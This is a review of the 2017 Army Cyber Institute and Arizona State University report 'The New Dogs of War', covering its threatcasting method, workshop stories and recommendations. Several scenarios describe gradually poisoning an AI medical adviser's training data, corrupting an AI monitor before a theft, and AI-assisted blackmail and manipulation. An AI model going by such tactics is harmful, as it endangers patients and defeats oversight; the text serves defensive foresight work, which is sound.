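# "The New Dogs of War": the 2017 Army Cyber Institute and Arizona State University report on weaponized AI

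## How the report was made, 2016 to 2017

*The New Dogs of War* (2017), by Johnson, Vanatta and colleagues, is a 170-page report on how criminals, terrorists and hostile states might use artificial intelligence (AI) against the United States in 2027. They define weaponized AI as AI used as a weapon, "intentionally or otherwise", so the term includes unplanned harm. They group the dangers under three headings: surveillance and coercion, the "AI weapons factory", and the careless destabilization of national security. The material came from threatcasting, a workshop method in which mixed groups write stories about threats ten years ahead and then work backwards to what could be done about them. The report includes the groups' unedited worksheets, so readers can follow a story from the roll of a die to the final text.

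The Army Cyber Institute sponsored "The New Dogs of War," by Johnson and colleagues, and Arizona State University published it. The institute, at the US Military Academy at West Point, is a mix of think tank and laboratory, and part of its job is to keep the Army from being surprised in cyberspace. The university's Threatcasting Lab studies possible threats ten years ahead and runs the workshops.

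Brian David Johnson directed the lab. Natalie Vanatta, an Army major with a doctorate who worked at the Army Cyber Institute, was the lab's senior adviser. Alida Draudt and Julia Rose West were its futurists. All four had taken part in an earlier workshop at West Point, and the 2017 report grew out of it.

### The West Point workshop of August 2016

Twenty-five people met at West Point for two days in August 2016 to imagine the cyber threats of 2026. Thirteen worked for the Army Cyber Institute. The others included a New York police officer, a Citigroup employee and Chris Claremont, who wrote the *X-Men* comics. Johnson set out the results in *A Widening Attack Plain*. His main argument was that cyber attacks, which had mostly meant stolen or leaked data, were spreading into the physical world, and that attackers would increasingly combine several kinds of attack.

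Johnson called one of the two main threats the "War on Reality". An autonomous system depends entirely on data for its information about the world, so an attacker who falsifies the data can make the system act on conditions that don't exist. If the system runs machines or moves goods, the damage becomes physical. AI could also help the attacker directly. In Johnson's example, a protester takes down a system for their own reasons, unaware of a criminal network whose AI has been monitoring for such openings and exploits this one.

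The other threat was called "Efficiency is Easy to Hack". Businesses automate to cut costs and raise output, and an attacker who knows what a system has been optimized for can predict how it will behave and exploit that. In one of the workshop's stories, which combined the two ideas, attackers use internet-connected household devices to flood an automated supply chain near the port of Red Hook in Brooklyn, and a dirty bomb reaches Manhattan. Johnson proposed international norms for cyberspace and closer work with industry and universities, arguing that the Army could not defend everything alone.

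He meant the 2016 report to lead to narrower workshops, and the institutions soon had a schedule for them. The Army Cyber Institute's *Threatcasting Report and Lab Series Envision Threats and Solutions*, published in February 2017, set out a plan for the new lab to hold two sessions a year for five years, alternating between the east and west coasts. The institute named four themes for the next session: the advance of AI, the shrinking room for covert intelligence work, the growing complexity of code, and the division of work between people and machines. AI was one of four themes when the invitations went out, but it became the subject of the whole of *The New Dogs of War*.

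### Tempe, May 2017

The second workshop, Threatcasting West, took place at Arizona State University in Tempe on 1 and 2 May 2017. The Threatcasting Lab's *Threatcasting West, 2017* (2017) gives the attendance as 47. The Secret Service sent people, as did several Army commands, including Army Cyber Command, and companies such as Intel, Lockheed Martin and Capital One. Academics came from Arizona State, the University of Arizona and Northeastern University, and cadets came from West Point and the Air Force Academy. The participants produced 22 threat futures, each a story about a specific person in a specific place who meets a threat in 2027.

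Six talks supplied the raw material:

- Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist, treated AI as a cultural category and imagined interviewing it: what is your name, who raised you, what are you not?
- Sam Harris, a writer, argued that people will keep improving machines until the machines surpass them, and that a slight mismatch of goals could then be fatal.
- David Gioe, a former CIA operations officer, made fourteen points about human spying in a networked world. It survives, he said, but keeping a cover story intact gets much harder.
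- Paul Thomas, the retired chief economist of Intel, warned that a hunt for threats can blind people to opportunities, and that rivals form coalitions and markets appear where nobody planned them.
- Andre LeBlanc, who ran an AI company, forecast exponential progress, with computers as intelligent as a person by 2035.
- Vanatta described a 2027 full of sensors and computing power, and wondered whether anyone could still keep an operation secret.

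Most of this was on video. Harris's contribution was an existing TED talk, and Bell's came from a conference where she spoke after the publisher Tim O'Reilly. Gioe and Thomas recorded messages for the occasion. Software transcribed everything, and nobody corrected the transcripts. Thomas's has so many inaudible passages that parts make no sense. Gioe and Thomas said almost nothing about AI, which fits the broader February brief better than it fits the report's title.

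### The four phases

Johnson and colleagues explain the procedure in an appendix. Before the workshop, the organizers ask senior figures what worries them, choose themes and speakers accordingly, and assign participants to groups of three or four. They deliberately mix ages and professions within each group, and the small size gives everyone a chance to speak. Most participants are expert practitioners, but the organizers add a few outsiders, trained futurists and young people.

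**Research synthesis** comes first. Everyone hears all the talks, but each group takes notes on only one. On a worksheet, the group lists the speaker's main points. Beside each point, it writes what the point implies for the future, whether that is good or bad, and what "we" should do about it. "We" can mean anyone from the group to the human race. The organizers then merge the sheets into one numbered list per speaker. Fifteen groups did this in Tempe, and the merged lists ranged from ten points for Gioe to twenty for Vanatta.

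Gioe warned that foreign intelligence services could obtain personal data on anyone with a security clearance, and he cited the 2015 theft of files from the US Office of Personnel Management, including his own. He immediately added that such data does not let a hostile service recruit or pressure the person, because turning information into leverage is harder than it sounds. The note-takers recorded the warning but left out the qualification, and three of the twelve groups drew the warning on the first day. The omission seems important to me because coercion of people with access became the report's leading threat.

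In the **futurecasting** phase, each group writes a story. The group rolls a 20-sided die to choose one point from each speaker's list, and the six points describe the world of the story. The group invents a person with a family, a job and a home, and decides what threat that person faces. It answers two of seven questions from that person's point of view, such as how they first notice something wrong. It then answers two of six questions as the attacker, such as what technology or partners the attack would need.

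The workshop used dice because people left to themselves pick "easy" points that match the future they already expect. A random draw makes a cyber officer build a story around an anthropologist's remark about myths, or an economist's about coalitions. The worksheet tells groups to choose quickly and not to fear contradictions. Draws are with replacement, so several groups can get the same point. On the first day, five groups drew Bell's remark that humans have always told stories about bringing things to life. The workshop tried only 22 of the more than six million combinations that six lists of that length allow.

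**Backcasting** means working back from the imagined future to the steps that would prevent it, soften it or allow recovery from it. Groups list *gates*, things that defenders control and can use against the threat between now and 2027, and *flags*, developments outside defenders' control that signal the future is approaching. Finally, they set *milestones*, concrete goals for 2018–2022 and for 2022–2026. In 2016 a gate was something the Army controlled. By 2017 the defenders included government and industry at large, which allowed recommendations for almost everyone.

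**Analysis** happens after the participants go home. The lab's team reads all the workbooks, clusters the stories by theme, compares the clusters with the talks, and looks for subjects that the speakers stressed but the groups ignored. It then adds outside research and writes the recommendations. Johnson had insisted in 2016 that no single future is correct and that the value lies in the aggregate, so the method depends heavily on this step. The appendix describes it less exactly than any other step, giving no rule for forming a cluster and no count of the stories behind each one.

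The groups did futurecasting and backcasting once on each of the two days, in sessions of one to two hours. On the second day, the organizers added a roll to decide whether the attacker was a criminal organization or a state, an extra "wild card" assumption, and a pause to debate the story with a facilitator.

### From "Hacked Doctor" to "Trust Fall"

Group 93, apparently a merger of groups 9 and 3, wrote "Hacked Doctor" on the first day. The dice gave it these six points:

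- Humans have long told stories about bringing things to life (Bell).
- There is an unregulated race to build the first superintelligent AI (Harris).
- People with security clearances are at more risk than ever (Gioe).
- Gains against other players lead to coalitions (Thomas).
- AI will equal one human's intelligence by 2035 and exceed all of humanity's by 2045 (LeBlanc).
- Governments may find it hard to conduct secret operations in 2027 (Vanatta).

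The group used this to create Lei, a married 37-year-old doctor in Taipei. Lei cannot keep up with medical progress and relies on an AI adviser, which someone hacks. She grows suspicious when it suggests something that conflicts with her training, such as a drug the patient may be allergic to.

The most careful part of the workbook describes the attacker's side. The attacker corrupts the adviser's training data a little at a time, so its advice shifts but stays believable. A service on the dark web sells access to particular people's AIs. Analysts map the people around a target, work out whose AIs they can influence, and plan how to use those AIs together. The attacker might want to make money, ruin the doctor's reputation, or harm a third party. The group also imagined lawyers hacking doctors' AIs to create malpractice suits.

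It is hard to see how the dice shaped this story. Vanatta's point about secrecy may have influenced the slow, hidden attack, but Lei has no security clearance, and the plot does not need a race to superintelligence. The premise is closest to a passage the group had not drawn, in which LeBlanc talks about a doctor who can no longer absorb new knowledge without AI. I suspect the dice served as a prompt here, and the group wrote the story it found plausible.

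The group proposed several gates: an AI that monitors other AIs for sudden changes in behavior, backups for restoring a clean version, firewalls, and multi-factor authentication. It also listed blockchain, a tamper-resistant shared ledger, with a question mark. The group left the column for who should be responsible blank.

The flags are odder, because only two of them signal the danger. In one, AI becomes a "must have" in some professions, and in the other, doctors without a certified AI struggle to get malpractice insurance. Both would deepen the dependence that the attacker exploits. But the group also listed a lie detector for AIs, AIs that develop a conscience and reject bad data, and better tools for writing secure AI, all of which would help Lei. The group evidently noticed that flags are "things we do not control" but overlooked that they should also herald the threat.

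The report's milestones for 2018–2022 were new programming languages for AI, strong authentication for AI updates, research into the problem, and training to help users spot inconsistencies. For 2022–2026, it proposed a "guardian AI" to watch over a person's other AIs and a public conversation about where the risks of AI outweigh the benefits.

The lab turned eight of the 22 futures into short printed stories, and this one became "Trust Fall". The story adds that Dr. Lei Lin worried about the stray cats of Taipei as a child and now practices in poor villages in rural Taiwan. It replaces the allergy with a young mother's stomach complaint, for which the AI recommends an unexpected treatment. Lei overrules the AI for the first time in two years. The story ends with her wondering whether it had been wrong before and who might be behind it.

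The printed version reads better but omits nearly everything a defender could use, including the poisoned training data, the market in access, the possible motives, and the gates, flags and milestones. A reader of "Trust Fall" alone could not tell an attack from an ordinary error. Readers learn that someone hacked the AI only if they follow the footnote to the workbook, about seventy pages later.

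### How closely the groups kept to the procedure

Some groups did not use the dice as intended. Group 14, which wrote about a refugee camp in Somalia where someone corrupts the software that hands out food, took all six of its points from Bell's talk. Group 5 took all six from LeBlanc's talk on both days. Perhaps the groups misread the instruction and rolled six times on one list. At least three of the 22 futures therefore lacked the mix of viewpoints that the dice were meant to produce.

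On the second day, Group 5 also reversed the backcasting by planning for the attacker instead of the defender. Its main character was a Chinese army commander who helps terrorists smuggle dirty bombs into American cities, and the group filled in the gates with the commander's steps: use the terrorists as a distraction, lay false trails, and let Beijing disown the commander if the plot comes out. The group's milestones are a timetable for the attack. They might help someone trying to think like an attacker, but they include no steps for a defender.

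Other groups ran out of time or ideas. Group 12 wrote "Let's Dance", about Ba Wei, a Chinese student in Portland, Oregon. A Chinese government AI is steering her family and online life. The group named three gates, all skills or tools held by hacktivists or by the student herself, but left the flags and milestones empty. Gaps like this hardly affect the list of threats, which needs only the stories. They matter more for the recommendations, because the lab drew on the backcasting to write them, and a future without flags has no warning signs to watch for.

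The lab printed Group 12's story anyway, as "Little Sister Lost". The sister's death drives the printed plot, but she does not appear in the workbook.

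## The threats it imagined for 2027

Johnson and colleagues called surveillance and coercion the clearest threat from the workshop and named the report after it. The title alludes to Act 3 of Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, in which Mark Antony, alone with Caesar's body, foretells civil war in Italy: "Cry 'Havoc,' and let slip the dogs of war." "Havoc" was a military order that freed soldiers to pillage and keep what they took. Johnson and colleagues read the dogs mainly as a metaphor for the collapse of law and order. Their new dogs are AI systems that spy on people and help an enemy force them to betray an employer or a country.

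### Surveillance and coercion

The argument starts from the traces people already leave in social media, medical records, security footage, phone locations and public records, which AI can merge into one profile. AI can profile a whole workforce and their families with little effort, so an attacker doesn't need to know in advance whom to watch. A criminal who wants to get into a bank can have an AI search all its employees, machines and procedures for the weakest point. If that is an employee with a secret, the criminal threatens to reveal it and demands a favor, gaining the help of someone who already has legitimate access to the bank.

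"The Edge of Nothing" follows this sequence closely. Harriet Downs programs trading bots for Goldman Sachs in London. In the printed story, a man with a lion tattoo stops her on the train and shows her a video of a drunken mistake. The original workbook, "1984 in 2027", explains how he got it. Harriet's augmented-reality glasses send video to Apple's servers, which a Russian gang hacked, finding footage of her affair with a colleague. The gang's bot had already learned from social media where she worked, and had tracked her through her phone, public cameras and wifi. She tells the gang how the trading algorithm works. A couple of weeks later she inserts the gang's code, and the bank sells millions of shares in companies whose stock the gang has bet against.

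The bank also has an AI, which looks for employees at risk of blackmail. It detects Harriet and her colleague together by running face recognition on the city's cameras, but the bank's security team reaches her just after she inserts the code. In the outcome the group preferred, the AI estimates her risk of blackmail at 83%, and the bank freezes her access and offers help before the gang contacts her. The group thought the AI might need her private email, card payments, phone location and the video from her glasses to do this, much of which the gang had stolen. The group asked how much intrusion employees would accept but didn't reach an answer. It wanted defenders to track people by the hardware address that a phone transmits over wifi, but it also wanted phones to disguise that address by default.

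The other stories that fit this threat are simpler:

- In "The Automatic Spy", activists opposed to technology use AI to discover that Rahul, a US Air Force major working in British intelligence, has hidden an emotional disorder, and they blackmail him into deleting their records.
- In "Little Sister Lost", a Chinese government program manipulates Ba Wei, a student in Oregon, with her parents' help.
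- In "Old Dogs. New Tricks.", Major Don Moore finds that Russia has spent ten years watching the US military through the AI that runs its supply chain.

Of the 22 workbooks, only Harriet's and Rahul's go from merged data to blackmail to betrayal. Nobody threatens Major Moore, and Ba Wei's AI uses advertisements and suggestions to influence her. The lab evidently counted spying and manipulation along with blackmail. That is reasonable, but the stories offer little support for coercion itself.

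David Gioe, the former CIA officer, had doubted in his talk that knowing a person's secret was enough to control them. He described recruitment as a cycle in which an officer spots a possible agent, assesses and develops them, recruits them, and then handles them. Online research can shorten parts of the cycle, but the officer still has to go through all of it. He thought no algorithm could replace an officer's feeling for whether an agent was reliable. If he was right, AI speeds up the search for targets and leaves the hardest work to people. Rahul's group seems to have partly agreed, since its activists spend weeks building a relationship with him.

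But Gioe was talking about agents who supply secrets over a long period, while Harriet's gang needs her for only a few weeks. A criminal might also make up for a low success rate by approaching many people. If one employee in a hundred gave in, a gang that approached a thousand would get ten helpers, but the other 990 could go to the police. Johnson and colleagues don't discuss this risk, and cheaper surveillance wouldn't reduce it.

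Gioe's objection does not apply to two futures that the lab did not print, because the attacker never needs the victim's cooperation. In one, foreign spies target a customs inspector at the port of New York and New Jersey. They change his drug test result from negative to positive so that his employer suspends him, then try to get a dirty bomb or a device for disabling electronics through the port. In the other, a cartel buys access to the virtual assistant on a North Carolina schoolgirl's phone. It adjusts the assistant's advice over several years and waits for a good moment to abduct her. These two futures make a better case for worrying about merged data than the blackmail stories do.

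Johnson and colleagues also claimed that scholars had neglected this whole class of weapon. They argued that public debate concentrated on superintelligent machines and on robots that kill without human approval, rather than on simpler "mid-level" weapons, which criminals and states could probably build sooner. They based the claim of neglect on a review of academic publications, but did not say how they searched or how many papers they read. One article they quoted is evidence against this claim. In 2016, Edward Moore Geist warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the problem went far beyond autonomous weapons, and that some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not pick and attack targets on their own. The wider subject has since received more attention. The US Army War College's podcast *The Weaponization of AI* discusses a book on AI in terrorism and warfare by several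 authors, one of them a visiting researcher at the Army Cyber Institute.

### The AI weapons factory

The second threat is that a rival could build such weapons undetected. A country that wants nuclear weapons has to gather plutonium, centrifuges and physicists, and foreign intelligence services can watch for them. Johnson and colleagues saw no equivalent signs for AI. A group building an AI weapon needs programmers, computers and data, and so does a game studio or a financial trading firm. The work needs few raw materials, and the people doing it can be in different countries.

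As a result, harmless start-ups will look suspicious to an inspector, and a real weapons project can pass as ordinary business. Johnson and colleagues concluded that governments would have to agree on reliable indicators before they could regulate AI weapons or write treaties about them. They doubted this would be easy, and asked how anyone could track a scientist's move "from game design to country overthrow". They also expected more people to be able to build these weapons as internet access spread and companies such as Google and Facebook opened their data sets to the public.

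The printed story "The AI Weapons Factory" comes from a workbook called "Revenge of the Luddites - Yub Nub". Gill Bates, a technology billionaire, moves in 2024 to a small, rich Middle Eastern state that has offered him tax relief and where a childhood friend runs the university. (The printed version renames him Gill Dougherty and has him trying to end climate change.) His team builds an AI to distribute electricity efficiently in cities, using neighboring countries' power grids as research material. The AI has to learn which power stations and connections matter most, which is the same information an army would need to black out a city. The friend passes the work to the government, which uses it to direct a robot army. In 2027 a small strike force attacks the most important parts of a neighbor's grid, and Gill recognizes his own AI in the choice of targets.

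The story improves on the general argument in one respect, by showing that an inspector could miss a weapon even with a perfect lie detector. Before the attack, an inspector visiting Gill's laboratory would have found researchers working on electricity, and they would have said so honestly.

But the group was less convinced than the lab that such a project would leave no traces. It noted that the state would need trained roboticists and an industrial partner to build the army. People might become suspicious if the partner made "tanks without seats", so the manufacturer would have to be part of the plan. The printed story omits all of this, including the robots. The claim that inspectors would have no indicators is therefore most convincing for attacks that use only software, such as the code Harriet inserts, because a robot army has to be manufactured. Johnson and colleagues themselves raised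 the idea of registering the computer hardware that enables AI, which would make little sense if inspectors could learn nothing from hardware.

"The New Dogs of War" also oversimplified the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. A centrifuge that enriches uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb, so nuclear inspectors also have to work out what a country intends to do with ordinary-looking equipment. This problem predates AI, although AI makes it much worse.

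### Careless destabilization

The third threat is the disruption AI could cause in society, which requires no weapon. Johnson and colleagues started from the common view that AI will disrupt work, the economy and culture. They argued that a government is careless if it keeps listing these effects without correcting them, and that the damage will eventually harm national security. They worried most about economic disruption, a loss of trust in AI, and a cultural backlash against it. An enemy could make each of these worse, for instance by persuading citizens that they are doomed and that their government can't help.

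"The New Dogs of War" gives weak examples of destabilization already under way. It cites the 2015 leak of customer data from Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs, and the decline of Yahoo, which it describes as closing although Yahoo had sold its internet business to Verizon. It also cites the 2017 cyber attacks on Ukraine and European companies, but concedes that AI did not lead them. These examples show that cyber attacks can damage confidence, but they provide little evidence of what AI adds.

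Johnson and colleagues then describe a race for "true" AI, a term they never define. Sometimes they seem to mean a sentient machine, and sometimes a product that could win a market. If a country with different values developed it first and controlled the supply, the United States could ban the technology and lose ground economically, or adopt it and try to add safety and moral limits afterward, which they thought rarely works. They concluded that the United States had to be first, and that a rival even a week ahead would have a significant advantage.

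Sam Harris's talk was probably one source of this idea. Harris imagined a machine that thinks a million times faster than its makers, so that a week of its work equals about 20,000 years of theirs. He feared that even a rumor of such a machine could make rival countries panic, so he wanted something like the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb, to study how to avoid an arms race. Johnson and colleagues invoked the project instead as a model for reaching a breakthrough before an enemy does. This is hard to reconcile with their warning about carelessness, because a country in a hurry has less time to correct its course.

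"A Hole in the Heart" shows that carelessness can do damage even without a race. Harmony, a single mother in Lagos, Nigeria, cannot afford a human doctor, so she uses an AI doctor that a start-up with charitable backing has supplied "with all good intentions". It diagnoses her baby with a genetic disease, and the treatment makes him worse. She loses faith in the AI and tries fake remedies, which do more harm. Later an aid worker notices that many local children are dying despite having access to the AI. The cause is pollution from the recycling of electronic waste, and the AI didn't recognize the symptoms because it had been trained on European patients.

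The printed version omits the European data and the pollution, saying only that the AI doctors have a flaw. It also specifies that the false diagnosis is sickle cell disease. This is an odd choice because the disease is far more common in Nigeria than in Europe, so an AI trained on European data would be more likely to miss it than to diagnose it falsely.

"James and the Giant Truck" is about a 55-year-old sanitation worker in Houston who rides in a self-driving garbage truck until the city no longer needs him. In the workbook, he starts sabotaging the system so that the city will pay him to fix it.

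### How much "weaponized" covers

When the group that wrote Harmony's story had to describe an adversary on its worksheet, it described a lack of medical research on people outside Europe. Nobody attacks Harmony, but her story still counts as weaponized AI because Johnson and colleagues included unplanned harm in the term.

Six of the 12 futures from the first day have no hostile outsider, and most of those six are about work:

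- Miguel, a teenager in New Mexico, wonders whether a college degree will still be useful when he graduates.
- A 14-year-old in a developing African country cannot find a way into a job market that AI has changed.
- A fast-food worker expects a machine to replace her.
- Meriam, a factory worker with asthma in Louisiana, finds that an AI has moved her and other people with health problems into the riskiest jobs. It had been exchanging data with a health insurer's AI.

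Harmony and James bring the total to six. All ten futures from the second day have an adversary because the organizers had added the die roll for the type of attacker. This change in procedure, not a change of mind among the participants, removed accidental harm from the second day's work.

The broad definition is useful because it covers the deaths in Lagos, which a study of AI threats that began by asking who the enemy was would have missed. Harmony's doctor and the hacked medical adviser in "Trust Fall" both give bad advice because of bad training data. A patient can't tell whether someone corrupted the data or nobody collected enough of it, and at first a hospital or a government may not know either.

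The monitoring AI and the backups proposed for "Trust Fall" would not help Harmony, though, because her AI doctor was wrong from its first day, so there is no change to detect and no clean copy to restore. Her group proposed medical research on more varied populations, adversarial testing of AI systems, and more human doctors. These measures are sensible, but none requires an army or an intelligence service.

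The definition also makes it hard to say what is not a weapon. The machine that takes the fast-food worker's job works as her employer intended. It may hurt her badly, but calling it a weapon adds nothing to the description and suggests an enemy who isn't there. Later writers have had similar trouble with related terms. In *AI Warfare*, Wang, Makanju and Shao say the idea of AI warfare is still "loosely defined". They treat it as strategic competition in which one side uses algorithms, training data and AI-generated content to influence an adversary's decisions and weaken its defenses. That definition covers Major Moore's supply chain but not Harmony or the unemployed. Johnson and colleagues would probably have done better to use two terms.

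### Patterns across the stories

After the workshop, the lab looked for themes across the futures and found that attackers nearly always worked slowly and in secret. In one workbook, criminals in Uganda steal oil in amounts too small for the plant's administrator to notice. Nobody invented a sudden weapon such as a "data grenade". Johnson and colleagues wondered whether quick attacks would still be possible in 2027, when sensors would be everywhere.

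A slow preparation can end in a fast attack, so the stories don't support that inference. In one story about a digital currency exchange, hackers spend months inside the system and gradually corrupt the AI that monitors it. Then they empty the reserves so suddenly that the chief executive learns of it from a customer's phone call. Natalie Vanatta had also asked the participants to think about how their attackers would prepare, so it is not surprising that they wrote so much about it.

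Misplaced trust was another theme. Johnson and colleagues argued that people trust digital technology from the start, whereas most people did not feel safe flying until after the Second World War, and that this trust might never return if an attacker broke it. They offered everyday examples, such as believing whatever Siri says, but no surveys. But several of the stories contain groups that reject AI altogether, and losing trust can be as dangerous as having too much of it. Harmony turns to fake medicine when she stops believing the AI. In Moore's workbook, Russia wants the Americans to lose confidence in their supply system and run it by hand, because the switch would cause confusion just before an operation in Syria. Simply raising the alarm could therefore help Russia.

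Johnson and colleagues wrote that in many futures, attackers took advantage of the upheaval caused by job losses. The workbooks contain few clear cases of this. The best is probably a drug cartel that uses social media to find vulnerable American teenagers, including Melanie in Ohio, whose father has recently lost his job. In most of the stories about unemployment, no outsider takes advantage of it. Johnson and colleagues also thought that alarming talk about job losses might destabilize society more than the losses themselves, and they wanted a "counter-narrative". They gave no evidence for the comparison, and a counter-narrative would help Miguel and the fast-food worker less than an income would.

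The lab also noticed that people, not machines, usually discovered the attack. Moore becomes suspicious when orders for rehydration salts quadruple after spoiled army rations cause an outbreak of diarrhea. Ba Wei finds the program manipulating her while working on a class project. Exceptions include the bank's AI in Harriet's story and the software that helps the Federal Reserve detect currency manipulation in another. Johnson and colleagues asked why an advanced AI couldn't detect an attack before the damage was done if a person could work out afterward what had happened. It is a good question, but the pattern is partly due to the worksheet, which made every group build its story around one person's experience.

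Finally, Johnson and colleagues saw a need for new norms of behavior around digital technology. They compared these to laws against texting while driving, and to the signs, fences and police at a beach on Saint Martin where jet engines can blow people into the sea. Such measures protect people who don't know about the danger, though they don't stop thrill-seekers. Similar measures might have helped Harmony, if the start-up had tested its AI on Nigerian patients and published the results. They would have helped Moore less, because people can only warn others about a danger they know of, and the Russians had hidden this one for ten years.

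## Its recommendations, and how defense and futures circles received it

Johnson and colleagues addressed their recommendations to universities, industry, non-profit organizations, individuals and government. They wrote no list for the Army, although it had sponsored the work. Johnson's report on the 2016 workshop included a section of "Army Direct Actions" with milestones four and eight years ahead. The change was probably deliberate. The opening pages of the 2017 report quote Fernando Maymi, who attended the first workshop for the Army Cyber Institute and the second for the company Soar Technology: "We can't let this be just an Army thing." Army officers could read the government list as partly theirs, but it doesn't mention soldiers, training or equipment.

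### Advice for five groups

"The New Dogs of War" recommends that universities teach ethics to AI developers, study how AI will affect jobs, and try to create an AI that checks whether other AI systems behave ethically. The last task is the hardest, because the checking AI must also keep behaving ethically. In the workshop's story about a digital currency exchange, hackers succeed by slowly corrupting the AI that monitors the system. Johnson and colleagues asked how anyone could protect such a monitor but had no answer.

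"The New Dogs of War" has a similar proposal for industry, in which a company would surround each algorithm with others: one to judge its ethics, one to follow its effects on people, and a "detective" to look for trouble. It also suggests that companies consider "kill" switches, which would lock an AI temporarily without destroying it. Such a switch is only useful if somebody knows that something is wrong, and in most of the stories the attackers stay hidden for months or years. Whoever notices the problem must also be able to use the switch. Gill, whose electricity AI ends up directing a robot army, could not have switched off a copy that a foreign government controlled.

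Other proposals for industry were to make sure no one person has too much authority over data, and to set up whistleblower programs that protect people from blackmail. Whistleblowers normally report what someone else has done, but Harriet Downs, the bank programmer whom a gang blackmails over an affair, would have to report herself. She might do so if the bank promised not to punish her. That promise would be hard to make to Rahul, the Air Force major with a hidden medical history, because his secret is a reason to take away his security clearance. Such programs would work best for people whose secrets are embarrassing but don't disqualify them from their jobs.

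"The New Dogs of War" recommends that non-profits campaign for a national data-protection law, press companies to design security in from the start, help train industrial workers, and encourage a "measured and pragmatic" public understanding of AI. They should also tell customers how secure their household devices are, and help the Cyber Independent Testing Lab build its framework for doing this. Individuals should ask how companies use their data, demand openness, and trust their gut when something seems wrong. Trusting her gut would be good advice for Dr. Lei, who rightly overrules her hacked medical adviser, but worse for Harmony, the mother in Lagos who stops trusting an AI doctor and turns to fake remedies.

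The government list is the most ambitious. It includes:

- international disclosure laws, under which anyone whom a country or organization approached about using AI for harm would have to report it
- registration of the computer hardware that enables AI, perhaps with an agency like the Food and Drug Administration certifying suppliers
- an international organization to oversee the development of AI and ensure that nobody weaponizes it
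- spot inspections by people at ports that rely on AI for security, with separate AI systems for inspecting goods, receiving them and guarding the port
- human-controlled backups of the data that employers use to vet their staff
- continued use of human spies, who may be the best way to tell real people from digital avatars.

The proposals for ports and vetting are the most practical, probably because they respond to a particular story, in which spies alter a customs inspector's drug test result so that his employer will suspend him. If someone regularly checked test results against a separate record, the spies would have to falsify both. The disclosure law fits the stories less well. Gill has nothing to disclose because nobody asks him to do harm, and the man who knows the plan is working for his own government.

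Johnson and colleagues rarely specified who should act on their proposals, and they set no deadlines. They called on the government to "explore and debate" disclosure laws and hardware registration, and to "explore" the international organization, but named no department, budget or treaty. The lab left the workshop groups' milestones out of the lists, even though it promises specific recommendations for the near and long term in its description of the method.

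The report also left out some useful ideas. *Threatcasting* (Vanatta and Johnson, 2018), a journal article explaining the method, used Gill's story as its worked example and reported his group's proposals. One that does not appear among the 2017 recommendations was for countries to secure their infrastructure and add backups to critical systems. This would make a power grid harder to knock out regardless of who built the weapon, and without anyone having to find the factory first.

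### Oversight and the race to be first

The proposal for an international organization is in tension with the claim that the United States must reach "true" AI before a country with different values does. Johnson and colleagues wanted investment to ensure that the first product on the market had "culturally appropriate values."

A country can lead in a technology and still accept limits on it, as the United States did when it built nuclear weapons first and later helped found an agency that inspects nuclear programs. But Johnson and colleagues had argued that inspectors could not distinguish an AI weapons project from an ordinary software company. If so, a rival could not check that an American project was peaceful and would have good reason to hurry as well. Yet Johnson and colleagues did not recommend looking for the indicators that inspectors would need.

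The report's broad definition of weaponization also complicates its recommendations. If unplanned harm counts, the international organization would have to supervise medical software and perhaps layoffs. Johnson and colleagues also asked who should be allowed to develop AI weapons, and where, which suggests a permit system more than a ban, but they didn't say whether the US Army would get a permit.

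Paul Thomas, the former Intel economist, gave the workshop an idea that might have helped. He pointed out that the most powerful player can gain by binding itself, because other countries may worry about what it will do. His example was an electricity company that builds its power plant next to a coal mine. The mine's owner might fear depending on one giant customer, who could later demand a lower price. Once the plant is built, the company depends on the mine too, which makes its promises more believable. By the same reasoning, the United States could open its own AI laboratories to inspection before asking others to do so, though it would give up some secrecy and perhaps some of its lead. Johnson and colleagues did not take up the idea.

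Gill's group went further and wanted AI research to be an open, collective project that no single country or company controlled, which is close to the opposite of a national race. Vanatta and Johnson called this goal "aspirational".

*The New Dogs of War* concluded by recommending that the government make basic AI research a funding priority, with the Manhattan Project as the model. But Johnson and colleagues wanted the money to encourage open sharing. They complained that companies could claim tax credits for research without publishing the results, while academics, who do publish, lacked data and computing power. They suggested that a company like Amazon could earn credits by sharing computing time with academic AI researchers instead of by spending on its own research.

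The credit is one of Johnson and colleagues' more concrete ideas, though they proposed no rate for it, and it would do nothing about the shortage of data. It would also make the race harder to win, because a professor who publishes a breakthrough makes it available to rival countries on the same day. They had warned that open data would help more people to build weapons, but they seem to have thought that the benefits of faster research were worth this risk. They noted that H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about atomic weapons had not stopped physicists, and said that nobody should let the media, storytellers "or even this report" delay AI.

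### Responses to the report and to the method

*The New Dogs of War* seems to have attracted no published reviews. West Point's online repository and at least one university library list the report, but the clearest journal citation is by Vanatta and Johnson, two of its own authors. The Army Cyber Institute issued a press release for the 2016 workshop's report, but apparently not for this one.

The trade press had also paid more attention to the earlier report, perhaps because one dramatic attack on Manhattan is easier to write about than eight short stories about garbage trucks, blackmail and supply chains. IT Business Edge's *Threatcasting 2026* had "Up to 2M Fatalities" in its headline, and the columnist joked that, if the report was correct, many readers would not live to see 2027. Datamation discussed the method and the imagined attack, and mentioned that a session in May would cover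 AI.

The report's method, threatcasting, was better received. According to Vanatta and Johnson, an innovation group at Cisco used it in 2017 to explore threats to digital supply chains. Help Net Security reported that ISACA, a professional association for information-technology auditors and security staff, had joined the effort. West Point's *Building relationships to combat future cyber threats* described a workshop that the Army Cyber Institute developed with the Army Reserve's 75th Innovation Command. The Secret Service later sponsored a study. Both ISACA and the Secret Service had sent people to Tempe, so participants evidently found the exercise worthwhile. That is some evidence that threatcasting helps people think, but it does not show that the futures were accurate.

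### Later threatcasting work

Johnson and Vanatta introduced the method to general readers in 2017 with the Slate article *What the Heck Is Threatcasting?* and to military modelers with their 2018 article. In 2021 they published the book *Threatcasting* with Cyndi Coon, the lab's chief of staff.

Vanatta and Johnson also tried to make the 2017 findings more persuasive. They wrote that more than ten of the workshop's stories concerned surveillance and coercion, a total that includes manipulation of vulnerable groups, espionage and ordinary crime. But the stories had only indirect ties to military life, and many senior leaders did not find them compelling. So the team wrote a new one, *Engineering a Traitor*, as a four-page graphic novella. In it, an AI targets Captain Jake Roberts, distorts what he sees of the world and nudges his behavior until he unknowingly becomes a threat to his own side.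 The plot relies on AI being very good at persuasion rather than on secrets or threats, so it avoids the doubts about blackmail that David Gioe, the former CIA officer, had raised.

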